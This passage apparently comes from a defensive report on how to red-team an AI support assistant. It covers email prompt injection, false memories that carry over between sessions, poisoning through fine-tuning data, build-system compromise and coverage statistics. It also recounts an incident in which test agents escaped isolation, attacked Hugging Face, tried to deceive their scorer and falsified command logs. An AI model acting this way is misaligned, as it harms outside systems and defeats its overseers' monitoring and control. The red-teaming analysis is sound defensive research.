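The assistant's reply is poor evidence of whether it took an unauthorised action. It may report a refund that never went through, or issue one and reply only about delivery times. The red team should connect the assistant to a copy of the refund function that records requests without moving money, then compare those records with what each user asked for. It should score the reply separately, because a false claim about a refund can cause a dispute even if the retailer loses no money.

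Each test also needs a control. The team can send the same email without the hostile instruction and check that the assistant behaves normally. If the assistant still pays the refund, the fault lies in how it handles refunds, and better protection against injection wouldn't fix that.

API tests need a different check because an attacker can recover a hidden dimension or a list of probabilities without making the model do anything wrong. Only the developer can confirm whether the recovered values are correct, as OpenAI did for Carlini, Paleka and colleagues. The testers should record the number of calls and their cost, and find out whether the developer noticed the traffic. They should also spread the calls over several accounts, because a per-account limit does little to stop an attacker who can open more accounts.

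Testing the assistant's memory takes at least two sessions. In the first, the assistant reads a test email containing a harmless false statement, such as an invented delivery preference. The team then deletes the email, starts a new conversation and asks a question whose answer would change if the assistant had remembered the statement. The team should also ask the question from another customer's account, because if accounts share memory, one email could affect people who have no connection with its sender.

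## Attacks that use more than one entry point

An attack path is the sequence of steps from an attacker's first input to the harm, where each later step depends on the result of an earlier one. A list of entry points leaves out that order. The retailer's list would show that customers can write to its inbox and its chat window, but not that a sentence in an email can affect a chat three weeks later, or what the assistant has permission to do by then.

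Steps that are harmless separately can also be harmful in sequence. Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker can chain permitted tool calls into an outcome nobody authorised. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call many real attacks "compositional". In their example, disguised instructions in a planted document make the model disclose its prompt and then use a tool with too much power. A red team could file that attack under retrieval, prompt leakage or tool use, but each label would describe only one step.

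Some attacks require the attacker to act at two entry points, such as planting a backdoor in training data and later typing its trigger. In others, the attacker acts once and the system carries the attacker's material to another entry point.

### A refund in two sessions

Suppose the retailer has fixed its refund function to check whether an order exists. It has also added a memory so that the assistant can recall earlier dealings with each customer. A customer who has bought a pair of boots, and intends to keep them, emails to ask about a delivery. The email also says, falsely, that a manager has agreed to refund the boots without a return. The assistant answers the delivery question, and the memory software saves the claim as a fact about the customer's account.

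Three weeks later, the customer asks for the refund in the chat window. The software loads the saved claim, the assistant treats it as settled, and the refund function issues the refund because the order exists.

| Step | Trust boundary crossed | Where a test of one entry point would stop |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the email | From the customer to the model's input | Testers of the inbox see a correct reply and no refund |
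| The memory software saves the claim | From one conversation to lasting records | Testers of the memory see a statement saved under the right customer |
| A later chat loads the claim | From lasting records to the model's input | Testers of the chat window use a new account, which has no false memory to load |
| The assistant requests the refund | From the model to a function that moves money | Testers of the function see that it checks the order |

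Four groups of testers could each report a pass, and the customer would still get the money.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar path in which the attacker controls only a document, web page or email that the assistant reads. The study recorded separately whether the system saved a false memory, whether it retrieved that memory in a later conversation and whether the memory changed what the assistant did. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8 per cent of the false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 15 of 200 that were meant to influence an agent's actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the attack succeeded at all three stages in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of tests of the assistant's behaviour.

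Multiplying the success rates of separate steps gives the rate for the whole path only if each rate is measured among the cases that passed the previous step. If the system saves 90 per cent of false claims, retrieves 60 per cent of those and acts on half of what it retrieves, the path succeeds 27 per cent of the time. What a published rate is a share of can be unclear. In their abstract, Pulipaka and colleagues give 60 to 89 per cent as the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's chosen action, but in their introduction they give the same range as the share of memories retrieved.

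Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later steps by planting false memories directly, because a model that rarely saves them would otherwise provide too few cases. After running the whole path, the retailer's red team could likewise start a test at each boundary as though the earlier steps had succeeded. This would show which boundaries would hold if the others failed.

A false memory can also affect more than one later session. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added hostile text to a single tool result and then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They built 155 sequences of tasks, tested five memory systems and found all five susceptible. The usual success rate covers only the session in which the agent reads the hostile text, so they used two measures for later sessions: the share of sequences in which the attacker succeeds at least once, and the share of all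 later tasks in which the attacker succeeds. If ten sequences each have ten later tasks, and five of the sequences contain one success each, the first measure is 50 per cent and the second is 5 per cent. The retailer can use the first to judge whether the attack can work and the second to get a better idea of how much harm it might do.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish the original false memory from later ones that grow out of it. After refunding the boots, the assistant's software might save a note that it gave the refund as agreed. That note appears to confirm the manager's approval, and it would remain even if staff found and deleted the first memory. Staff cleaning up after such an attack therefore need to check everything the software has saved since the first false memory.

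Microsoft (2026) includes "Establish intent and provenance before persistence" among its design principles for memory. For the retailer, this would mean recording where each claim came from and refusing to save a manager's approval that appears only in a customer's email. A refund function that checks whether the boots have come back would also prevent this loss, but a false memory could still cause other harm, such as sending the next parcel to the wrong address.

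### Conversations that become training data

Unlike a false memory, a feedback loop can change the model's weights. The retailer fine-tunes its model on past support conversations, so what a customer types into the chat window may become training data. Batzolis and colleagues point out that hostile feedback can return to the training data in this way and carry a problem from one version of a system to the next. They base this on an analysis of the lifecycle, not on an experiment.

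The customer's text first enters through the chat window, but the red team should also list the fine-tuning data as an entry point. When the retailer's engineers copy conversations into the training set, the text crosses a second trust boundary that needs its own defences. Limiting what the assistant may do during a chat does not stop the text from influencing next month's model, and deleting the conversation after training does not undo that influence.

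Having many honest customers gives the retailer only limited protection, because Souly and colleagues found that adding clean examples did little to weaken a fine-tuning attack, and a patient attacker could open a hundred chats. However, the attacker writes only the customer's side of each chat, so they have to get a bad answer from the assistant before the model can learn to repeat it. A successful jailbreak could therefore do harm in the chat itself and again later, when the model is trained on that chat. If the retailer selects training conversations by customer rating, the attacker can also rate the bad answer highly.

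Testing only the chat window would not show whether conversations reach the training set or change the model. To test the whole loop, the red team could use an invented, harmless phrase in chats from several test accounts, rate the answers, and check whether those conversations reach the next training set. If they do, the team could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on that set and check whether the copy has learned the phrase.

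### Build and monitoring systems

The retailer depends on records to know that a model passed its tests and has not changed since. An attacker who controls the systems that produce those records can change the model and hide the change. Batzolis and colleagues describe a cascade in which an intruder in the build system releases a poisoned model with false test records and no alerts.

Most attacks on a model leave traces that monitoring software could find. In the cascade, the attacker can also remove those traces, because companies use the same systems to apply their safeguards and to monitor for problems. The cascade is hypothetical, but it shows a weakness in the advice to test a model, sign it and reject any other file. If the build system both runs the tests and holds the signing key, an intruder in that system can sign a substitute model.

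A red team could test this in a copy of the build system, using one engineer's access to try to release a harmless but recognisable substitute model and see who noticed. If the only alarm came from software that the same engineer could switch off, the retailer would effectively have no independent check. A fairly cheap remedy is to store the approved model's cryptographic hash on a machine that the build system cannot alter, and to repeat a few tests from that machine.

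### Messages between agents

Attack paths are harder to follow when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. If the retailer's assistant sends summaries of customers' emails to a supplier's ordering agent, a false claim in an email reaches the supplier in a message from a known business partner. The supplier's agent may give the claim more weight than it would if it came in a stranger's email. Because the retailer can't see the resulting order and the supplier can't see the original email, they would need a joint test, with a harmless marker in the email and a dummy ordering system, to follow the whole path.

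A false claim can spread through a system with several agents. Suppose each agent that accepts the claim passes it to ten others, and one in five of those accepts it too. Each affected agent then affects two more on average, so the number of new cases doubles every round. If only one in 20 accepts it, the number halves every round and the claim eventually stops spreading. The success rate against a single agent is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless the tester also knows how many others that agent can reach.

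The most detailed record of spread among real agents is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes an accident rather than a controlled experiment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tests, intending to keep them isolated from one another. One agent began leaving messages in an internal store of software packages that the agents shared, and others found them. METR reconstructed what followed from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

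Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. About 1,200 agents eventually took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When some of them began to attack Hugging Face, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on this message board joined in.

These figures show how quickly agents joined, but not how far the messages caused them to misbehave, because there was no comparison group without a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents were probably stuck and looking for another way to succeed before they read any messages. Researchers could measure the messages' effect in a controlled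 experiment by giving two groups of agents the same tasks, letting only one group exchange messages, and providing no real systems to attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and blocked direct access to the internet. The agents got around that restriction and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

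METR counted about 700 agents in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. No outsider had directed them. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal its answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the answers without completing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the answers the agents already had would have earned full marks.

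OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's reading better explains why agents continued after they had the answers, though its evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could redact the published report. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they warn that these agents made mistakes.

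The incident also included small-scale attempts to hide changes from the people who monitor a system. METR found falsified records of agents' commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it reviewed. All were small, obvious trials. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different runs or different logs.

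### Whether the incident had an entry point

Hugging Face's threat model can cover this attack without a new concept, because the agents were outsiders who got in with exposed passwords and through datasets they uploaded. OpenAI's case is harder to cover, because no outside attacker had put anything into its system.

One answer is that the test environment was a trust boundary that failed. If OpenAI regards its agents as untrusted, the package store was their entry point to the rest of its network. On this view, a red team can take the agents' place inside the environment and try to get out, and OpenAI can add barriers that do not all depend on the same software.

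The events before the attack support this view. In May, agents had already used the package store to exchange messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI then fixed several weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood why the messages mattered.

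A failed boundary does not explain why the agents tried to cross it, or how a model can cause harm with permissions it already has. For example, the retailer's assistant is allowed to issue refunds. If the retailer told it to close as many complaints as possible, it might pay refunds that the retailer did not owe, even though there was no attacker and it crossed no boundary.

The other answer is to give the system's own conduct a separate entry in the threat model, which would list conditions under which a model might cause harm, rather than places where an attacker might get in. OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models trained to keep working for a long time, and messages from other agents. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching a result in unintended ways, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had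 increased during one training run.

Calling that training run the entry point would put it in the same category as poisoned data and send investigators looking for an attacker who did not exist. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

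The message board was an entry point for agents that joined projects because other agents had assigned them work. For these agents, the board was much like an inbox, and the sender was in the position of an attacker. That description does not fit the first agent to propose an attack, because no earlier message had suggested it.

A threat model for agents therefore needs to list both the boundary and, separately, the model's own conduct. The term "entry point" is best kept for the boundary, because if it also covered conduct, defenders could no longer use it to decide where to put a defence.

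The boundary and the model's conduct need different tests. To test the boundary, testers try to escape by any means they can find. To test conduct, they give the model impossible tasks and fake opportunities to cheat, then vary its instructions, its working time and its contact with other agents. OpenAI created such an evaluation after the incident. In preliminary experiments, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, could reduce attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1 per cent of their previous rate. If that result holds, testing conduct on the bare model could greatly overstate the risk from the finished product, while testing the product could greatly understate the risk inside the developer's own laboratory.

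## What an entry-point taxonomy implies for test coverage

A list of entry points helps a red team see what it has not tested. If a retailer's testers have spent three weeks attacking its assistant through the chat window but have never sent it a hostile email, the list shows that email is untested. Coverage is the share of listed entry points that a test programme has tried, so a coverage figure means little without the list.

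The argument for measuring coverage by entry point has three premises:

1. Every attack has to enter the system somewhere.
2. The taxonomy lists the places where an attack can enter.
3. Success or failure at one entry point is weak evidence about the others.

If all three are true, an untested entry point is a known gap, and the retailer should report its results separately for each entry point. Verma and colleagues similarly conclude that red teaming must cover the whole application, because retrieval, filters and tools add to what the model alone can do.

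### Gaps in the list

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but only for attacks in which somebody puts something into the system. A red team could test every entry point and still miss a thief who copies old support tickets from an unprotected server, fine-tuning that accidentally weakens the model, and agents that misbehave without an outside attacker.

The second premise is harder to defend because systems change. When the retailer gave its assistant a memory, it added a place where false statements could persist. Connecting the assistant to a supplier's ordering agent would add another route for outsiders' text. A list made before those changes would overstate coverage.

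Published lists also go out of date. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of attacks on deployed models from 932 papers. They estimate that about 18 per cent of newly reported attacks add something new to it, though they warn that errors in their automated extraction could affect this rate. New attacks can use existing entry points, so a list of entry points probably goes out of date more slowly than a list of attacks. They also added 106 of the taxonomy's 507 entries themselves, including instructions hidden in calendar invitations, because no paper in their collection mentioned them. A red team that copied its list from the literature could miss such entries.

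Some omissions are hard for the deployer to see. Batzolis and colleagues describe how a provider's servers may keep intermediate results in a shared cache to save computation, which can let one customer's text leak into another's answers. The retailer might never think to list the developer's other customers as a source of risk.

The retailer should therefore date its list, review it whenever engineers connect something new, and have testers work without it some of the time. If they find an attack that doesn't fit any existing row, the retailer should add a new one.

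### How far one result carries

Good evidence supports the third premise, at least for entry points that put the model in different situations. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding setting. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1 per cent. The coding result alone gave no reason to expect these success rates.

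Test results from a chat website may not apply to the API. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

A defence at one entry point can make another more vulnerable. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow hostile instructions in text that users pasted into the conversation. A red team that tested only tool results would have recorded an improvement and missed this regression.

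But results at different entry points are related. The same weights process emails and chat messages, so a model that resists hostile text in one may well resist it in the other. How widely a result applies also depends on why it occurred. Suppose a tester gets a false refund through the chat window because the refund function doesn't check whether the order exists. That one success reveals a flaw that is present at every entry point. A failed attempt is much less informative, because the chat window may have blocked something that the inbox would let through.

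A combined success rate can hide a weak entry point, which is a good reason to report results separately for each one. If testers made 300 attempts through chat with no successes and 20 through email with five, the combined success rate would be 1.6 per cent. The rate for email would be 25 per cent, and an attacker is free to use only email.

If an entry point is untested, the retailer has no test results to show whether it is weak. The retailer may have good reasons not to test it, such as a control elsewhere that limits the harm, but it should record those reasons.

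### Testing as if the attacker had already got in

Some controls limit the harm from several entry points. Suppose the refund function needs a staff member's approval to pay more than £50 and never pays more than £1,000 a day in total. These limits work the same way whether the assistant requests a refund because of a hostile email, a false memory or a backdoor in its weights.

A red team can test the controls around an assistant without finding an attack that compromises it. In an assumed-breach or assumed-compromise test, the team assumes that the attacker already controls the assistant, then checks how much damage the rest of the system allows. For an assistant that issues refunds, the testers replace the model with a simple program that sends whatever requests they choose, and connect it to a copy of the refund function that moves no money. They might request a refund above the limit,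 many refunds just below it, two refunds for one order, or a payment to a different customer. They also measure how long staff take to notice.

If the daily limit holds and staff take two days to notice, the retailer can lose at most about £2,000 through this function. That estimate doesn't depend on how likely an attacker is to take control of the model, which is much harder to measure.

The team should also find out which control stopped each request. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran 17 fixed probes against dummy targets, varied the defences and recorded what changed. The retailer could similarly switch off one control at a time in its test copy. If only the daily limit stops a series of small refunds, the retailer has no second defence against them.

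Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend several defences for tools that can be tested in this way, including restricting permissions to what a task needs, requiring human approval and keeping a log of transactions. Who should approve an action depends on who the attacker is. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google's defences include requiring users to confirm risky actions, which makes sense when a third party is trying to harm the user. But a customer who is trying to get a false refund would confirm it, so the retailer needs its own staff to approve the payment.

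Damianakis and Psounis provide some evidence that controls around a model can stop attacks that the model itself does not resist. They replayed injections that had worked against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, with each of three defences placed around it. Across 351 scenarios, the injections succeeded 7.7, 2.6 and 8.3 per cent of the time with the three defences. The defences also made the agent 18 to 32 percentage points worse at its ordinary tasks. The attacks were not adapted to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better. All the injections arrived in material that the agent read, so the experiment does not show that the same defences would contain a backdoor.

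Containment has two other limits. A cap on refunds doesn't prevent harm done by words alone, such as telling customers the wrong returns period. The cap may also fail if malicious code in a downloaded model file steals the password for the retailer's payment system, because the attacker can then bypass the refund function. The retailer should keep that password on a separate machine and include this case in its test.

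An assumed-compromise test is best recorded by the harm it tests for. For example, a successful test of refund limits is evidence about false refunds from most entry points, but not about other harms an attacker might cause through those entry points.

### A table for the support assistant

The table below combines six entry points with the four attacker goals introduced earlier, which gives 24 cells. Each cell contains one example of what a tester could look for.

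| Entry point | Confidentiality | Privacy | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | A trigger makes the model repeat its system prompt | A trigger makes an agent send customer data to an outsider | The model prefers a rival's products | A trigger makes the model produce gibberish |
| Fine-tuning data | Planted tickets teach the model to reveal refund rules | Planted tickets teach it to recite customers' addresses | Planted tickets teach it to approve false refunds | Planted tickets teach it to refuse ordinary questions |
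| Model files | Loading code copies the system prompt | Loading code copies conversations | An adapter contains a backdoor that approves refunds | An altered tokenizer garbles answers |
| Chat | A customer obtains the system prompt | A customer obtains another customer's address | A customer talks the assistant into a false refund | Long requests use up the retailer's quota |
| API | Token probabilities reveal hidden instructions | Repeated queries extract personal data from training | Unusual settings get round the model's rules | Someone with a stolen key uses up the quota |
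| Documents and tool results | An email makes the assistant disclose its prompt | An email makes it send out a stranger's order history | An email causes a false refund | A help page stops it from answering |

A red team that tries all four goals, but only through the chat window, covers four of the 24 cells, or 17 per cent. If it also tries them through documents and tool results, it covers eight cells, or 33 per cent. A team that only tries to get refunds through chat covers one cell, or 4 per cent, however long it spends.

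While the retailer uses a hosted model, only the developer can examine the pretraining data and the original model files, so the retailer cannot test those two rows itself. Removing their eight cells would leave 16, and the team that tested chat and documents could then report 50 per cent coverage without any more testing. It is better to keep the rows, mark them as the developer's responsibility and attach whatever evidence the developer supplies.

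That evidence may be limited. Batzolis and colleagues examined which lifecycle stages the EU's AI Act, a voluntary US framework and an international standard cover. Ten of the 11 provisions that apply to data and model development concern how developers make decisions. All 22 that apply at or after the handover to distribution require evidence, such as documents or logs. A retailer could therefore have thorough records about deployment and few about the stages it cannot inspect.

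### Weights, and why attackers can ignore them

Counting cells gives a poisoned pretraining corpus the same weight as a hostile email. The retailer may reasonably weight each entry point by its risk instead. Suppose it gives chat 25 per cent, documents and tool results 40 per cent, and the other four entry points 35 per cent between them. Testing chat alone then covers 25 per cent of the weighted total, and testing documents and tool results as well raises coverage to 65 per cent.

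These weights are invented for illustration. Real weights would need estimates of how often attackers are likely to target each entry point, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. The retailer could start with its records of past fraud, the number of people who can write to each entry point and the value of what the assistant can reach from there. The damage-to-effort ratio that Manadhata and colleagues used for SAP's software is one way to combine such estimates.

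Reasonable people could still disagree about the weights. If a manager at the retailer cut the weight for documents and tool results from 40 per cent to 20 and added the difference to fine-tuning data, the same two-part programme would cover 45 per cent. The retailer should publish the unweighted figure as well, so that nobody can improve the result just by changing the weights.

Iyer and colleagues show how much weighting can matter. Their table also has 24 cells, but it pairs four attacker targets with six kinds of technique and excludes attacks on training. They found that three widely used benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together covered at most six cells, or 25 per cent. When they weighted each cell by the number of attacks in their taxonomy that fell within it, the figure rose to about 80 per cent. Researchers have studied jailbreaks far more than attacks that disrupt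 a service, and HarmBench tests the kinds of jailbreak they have studied most.

The researchers argue against the higher, weighted figure because using it confuses research attention with the importance of a threat. Their objection is sound, but the lower, unweighted figure also has a problem. One of the six covered cells, the one for stealing information through indirect injection, contains none of the 507 entries in their taxonomy, yet it adds four percentage points to the unweighted figure and nothing to the weighted one.

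A more basic objection to weights is that the attacker chooses where to attack. Damianakis and Psounis make this point about techniques. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best attacker who uses only class c. The system is only as strong as its lowest R(c). If testers try only some classes, the lowest R(c) they find will overestimate the system's strength unless they include its weakest class.

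Suppose an assistant would resist 95 per cent of attacks through chat, 80 per cent through documents and 40 per cent through fine-tuning data. A team that tested only chat and documents would report a worst case of 80 per cent, when the true figure is 40. Giving fine-tuning data a weight of 5 per cent would make the coverage figure look good, even though attacks through that data would be just as likely to work. Weights are useful for deciding what to test first, but a low weight does not justify leaving an entry point untested indefinitely unless few attackers could reach it or the harm would be small.

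### How the list changes the figure

Dividing the lifecycle into more or fewer stages can change the coverage figure much more than additional testing does. A team that tests one stage has covered 50 per cent of a two-stage scheme, 12.5 per cent of an eight-stage scheme and 3 per cent of a 32-stage scheme.

The retailer's own table has the same weakness. Merging pretraining data and model files into one row, "the model as supplied", would leave 20 cells. Coverage would then rise from 17 to 20 per cent for testing chat alone, and from 33 to 40 per cent for testing chat and documents, without any improvement in security.

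Coverage can also fall when a list grows. In tests against Qwen3.6-35B, the attack program built by Damianakis and Psounis succeeded with 78 of the 132 varieties of injection in their taxonomy, or 59 per cent. If other researchers identified 20 more varieties, the same 78 successes would be 51 per cent. A fall from one year to the next could therefore mean that the red team has done less or that it now knows about more attacks. To compare two years fairly, the team should calculate coverage for both years with the old list and with the new one.

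The table also leaves out attacks that use more than one entry point. Six entry points give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. Order matters because a customer who plants a false claim by email and later uses it in chat is making a different attack from one who says something in chat that affects how the assistant reads a later email. A team that tests chat and documents together, in both orders, has covered two of the 30 pairs, or 7 per cent, although it has covered 33 per cent of the table's cells. Each pair could serve any of the four goals, which makes 120 combinations.

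A pair of entry points is worth testing if something from the first can persist or travel far enough to affect what happens at the second, so not every pair needs a test. For example, testing email followed by chat would matter much less if the assistant had no memory. The retailer can find the important pairs by tracing what data its software stores and where it sends that data.

### Coverage measures in use

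Software engineers have long measured how much of a program their tests run, for example as a share of its lines. Researchers have adapted the idea to neural networks by counting which internal units a set of tests activates. *RACC* (2026) observes that these measures suit small networks but need too much computation to be practical for large language models. It proposes measuring a smaller number of safety-related directions in the model's internal activity. Such a measure could show that 1,000 differently worded prompts have nearly the same effect inside the model. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and it would not show whether anyone had tested the retailer's inbox.

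Measures of red-teaming coverage usually start from a list of threats. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a test programme activates. *ASPIRE* (2026) counts unique combinations of consequence, injection method and agent environment. Its count is closer to the retailer's table because it records both what the attacker achieved and how.

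Many of these measures count a category as covered only when an attack succeeds, so a perfectly secure model would have zero coverage however thoroughly the team tested it. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) notes that high coverage on its own measure can mean either that the red team is good or that the model is unsafe. Damianakis and Psounis's attack program succeeded with 31 of 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B but only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5. It tried the same techniques on both models, but used fewer scenarios and a stricter counting rule for Haiku. Most of the difference probably reflects how well the two models resist attacks.

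The retailer should therefore count the cells it has tried and report its successes separately. Counting successes by technique is still useful for finding out whether an attacker has many methods that work or just one. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 84.1 per cent of the scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, about twice as many as the most wide-ranging version of the program built by Damianakis and Psounis. Yet its successful attacks used only 21 techniques, and over 99 per cent of those attacks included a claim of authority. Training a model on those attacks alone might protect it against one kind of argument and leave it exposed to others.

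A search that maximises successes can also miss weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis cite a comparison from *ASPIRE* in which a search that kept refining successful attacks succeeded 45.5 per cent of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that kept looking for new attacks succeeded 40 per cent of the time but found 81. A red team that rewards its testers for each success may therefore end up with a long list of similar problems.

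### Breadth and depth

The number of cells tried measures the breadth of testing, but not how thoroughly the team tested each cell. The same entry in the table could represent a single email or 10,000 automated attempts.

Kaur's calculation also gives an upper limit on an attacker's success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For n such attempts, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

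The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers had no success against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios the model would meet, we could be 95 per cent confident that attackers could break less than about 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios. The sample was probably not random, since test designers tend to choose situations they have already thought of.

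Even with an upper limit of 1 per cent on its success rate, an attack can be likely to succeed if it is repeated often enough. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, a team that makes 300 attempts has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. The retailer could easily receive a clean report and then lose money to the same attack.

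To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of success, the team would need about 58,000 attempts without a success. That may be practical for automated messages in a test copy of the chat window, but not for experiments that require training a model each time. Where it isn't, limiting how often an attacker can try may do more good than further testing.

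With a fixed number of attempts, testing more cells means testing each one less thoroughly. If the retailer can make 300 attempts and puts them all in the four chat cells, each cell gets 75. If none succeeds, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 4 per cent for each cell. If the retailer spreads the attempts over all 24 cells, each gets about 12, and the limit with no successes is about 22 per cent. A few attempts in every cell can reveal a serious weakness that nobody suspected, but they cannot show that a cell is safe.

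A large table also makes it more likely that some clean results are due to luck. Suppose an attacker would succeed 1 per cent of the time in every cell, and the team makes 300 attempts in each. The chance that at least one of the 24 cells appears clean is about 70 per cent. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* proposes replacing simple coverage counts with a score that accounts for this statistical uncertainty. The retailer could do this informally by writing the number of attempts and the upper limit in each cell.

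Automated testers can also produce different results each time. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran 400 penetration tests in which AI models attacked the same vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the system in 85 per cent of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56 per cent. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, so it was the better choice for finding many ways in. A single GPT-4o-mini run had a 44 per cent chance of missing a full exploit, and three independent runs would have reduced this to about 9 per cent.

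### Attackers who learn

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An adaptive attacker, however, learns from failures. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated method that makes random changes to an attack and keeps only those that increase its estimated chance of success. By the 300th attempt, such an attacker may be much more likely to succeed than at the first. Therefore, 300 unrelated messages that all fail do not set an upper limit on how often this attacker would succeed.

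In experiments with Qwen3.6-35B, a standard injection from a public benchmark succeeded in 10.4 per cent of scenarios. When the attack program could rewrite the injection up to 600 times per scenario, using feedback on its failures, the success rate rose to 68.2 per cent. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a study of 12 defences. Attackers' originally reported success rates were near zero against most of these defences, but exceeded 90 per cent against most of them once the attackers adapted.

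Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than a calculation assuming independence predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Independent attempts with the same chance of success would have given about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. The gap is in the same direction but smaller for the newer Claude Opus 5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates of 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, compared with about 3 per cent if attempts were independent.

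A likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 63 per cent of situations have a weakness that each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of exploiting, and the other 37 per cent resist every attempt. The overall success rate would be 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 34 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100, almost exactly the rates The Decoder reports. The match does not prove this explanation, and a more inventive attacker might succeed in some of the situations that seemed secure. But the average can mislead the retailer, because if its inbox is one of the easy situations, an attacker will succeed there much sooner than the average suggests.

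Even a long adaptive search may miss an effective attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 adaptive attempts in 60 per cent of scenarios. It survived in 36 per cent when the attacker used only one technique, text that imitates the structure of a conversation. The general search evidently underused that technique, so a tester who relied on the general search would have underestimated the danger.

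A useful entry in the retailer's table would therefore describe the attacker as well as the result. For false refunds through email, it might read "no success in 300 attempts over five days, by two testers who could see every reply and change their approach". Another team could then repeat the test with more time, or with testers who know the name of the refund function.

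## What red teams test in practice, and what access they have

Developers describe much of their red teaming in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Even the most detailed cards cover some entry points at length and others barely at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has about 210 pages, including nine on prompt injection and 49 on an assessment of the model's own conduct. The passages on the training data and the workers who help produce it fit on two pages.

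Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra filters that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those filters in Mythos for organisations it has vetted. A result for one version may not hold for the other, so Anthropic notes in each section of the card which one it tested.

### What developers publish for each entry point

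The table shows how the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats each entry point.

| Entry point | Treatment in the card |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Mentioned: Anthropic removes duplicates and filters the data. No heading on poisoning |
| Instruction examples and preference labels | Mentioned: crowd workers choose between answers. No heading on planted examples or labels |
| Fine-tuning services and model files | No heading |
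| Chat and API | Results for harmful requests and for attempts to get round the filters. No heading on what API settings reveal |
| Documents and tool results | Results for coding, computer use and browser use |

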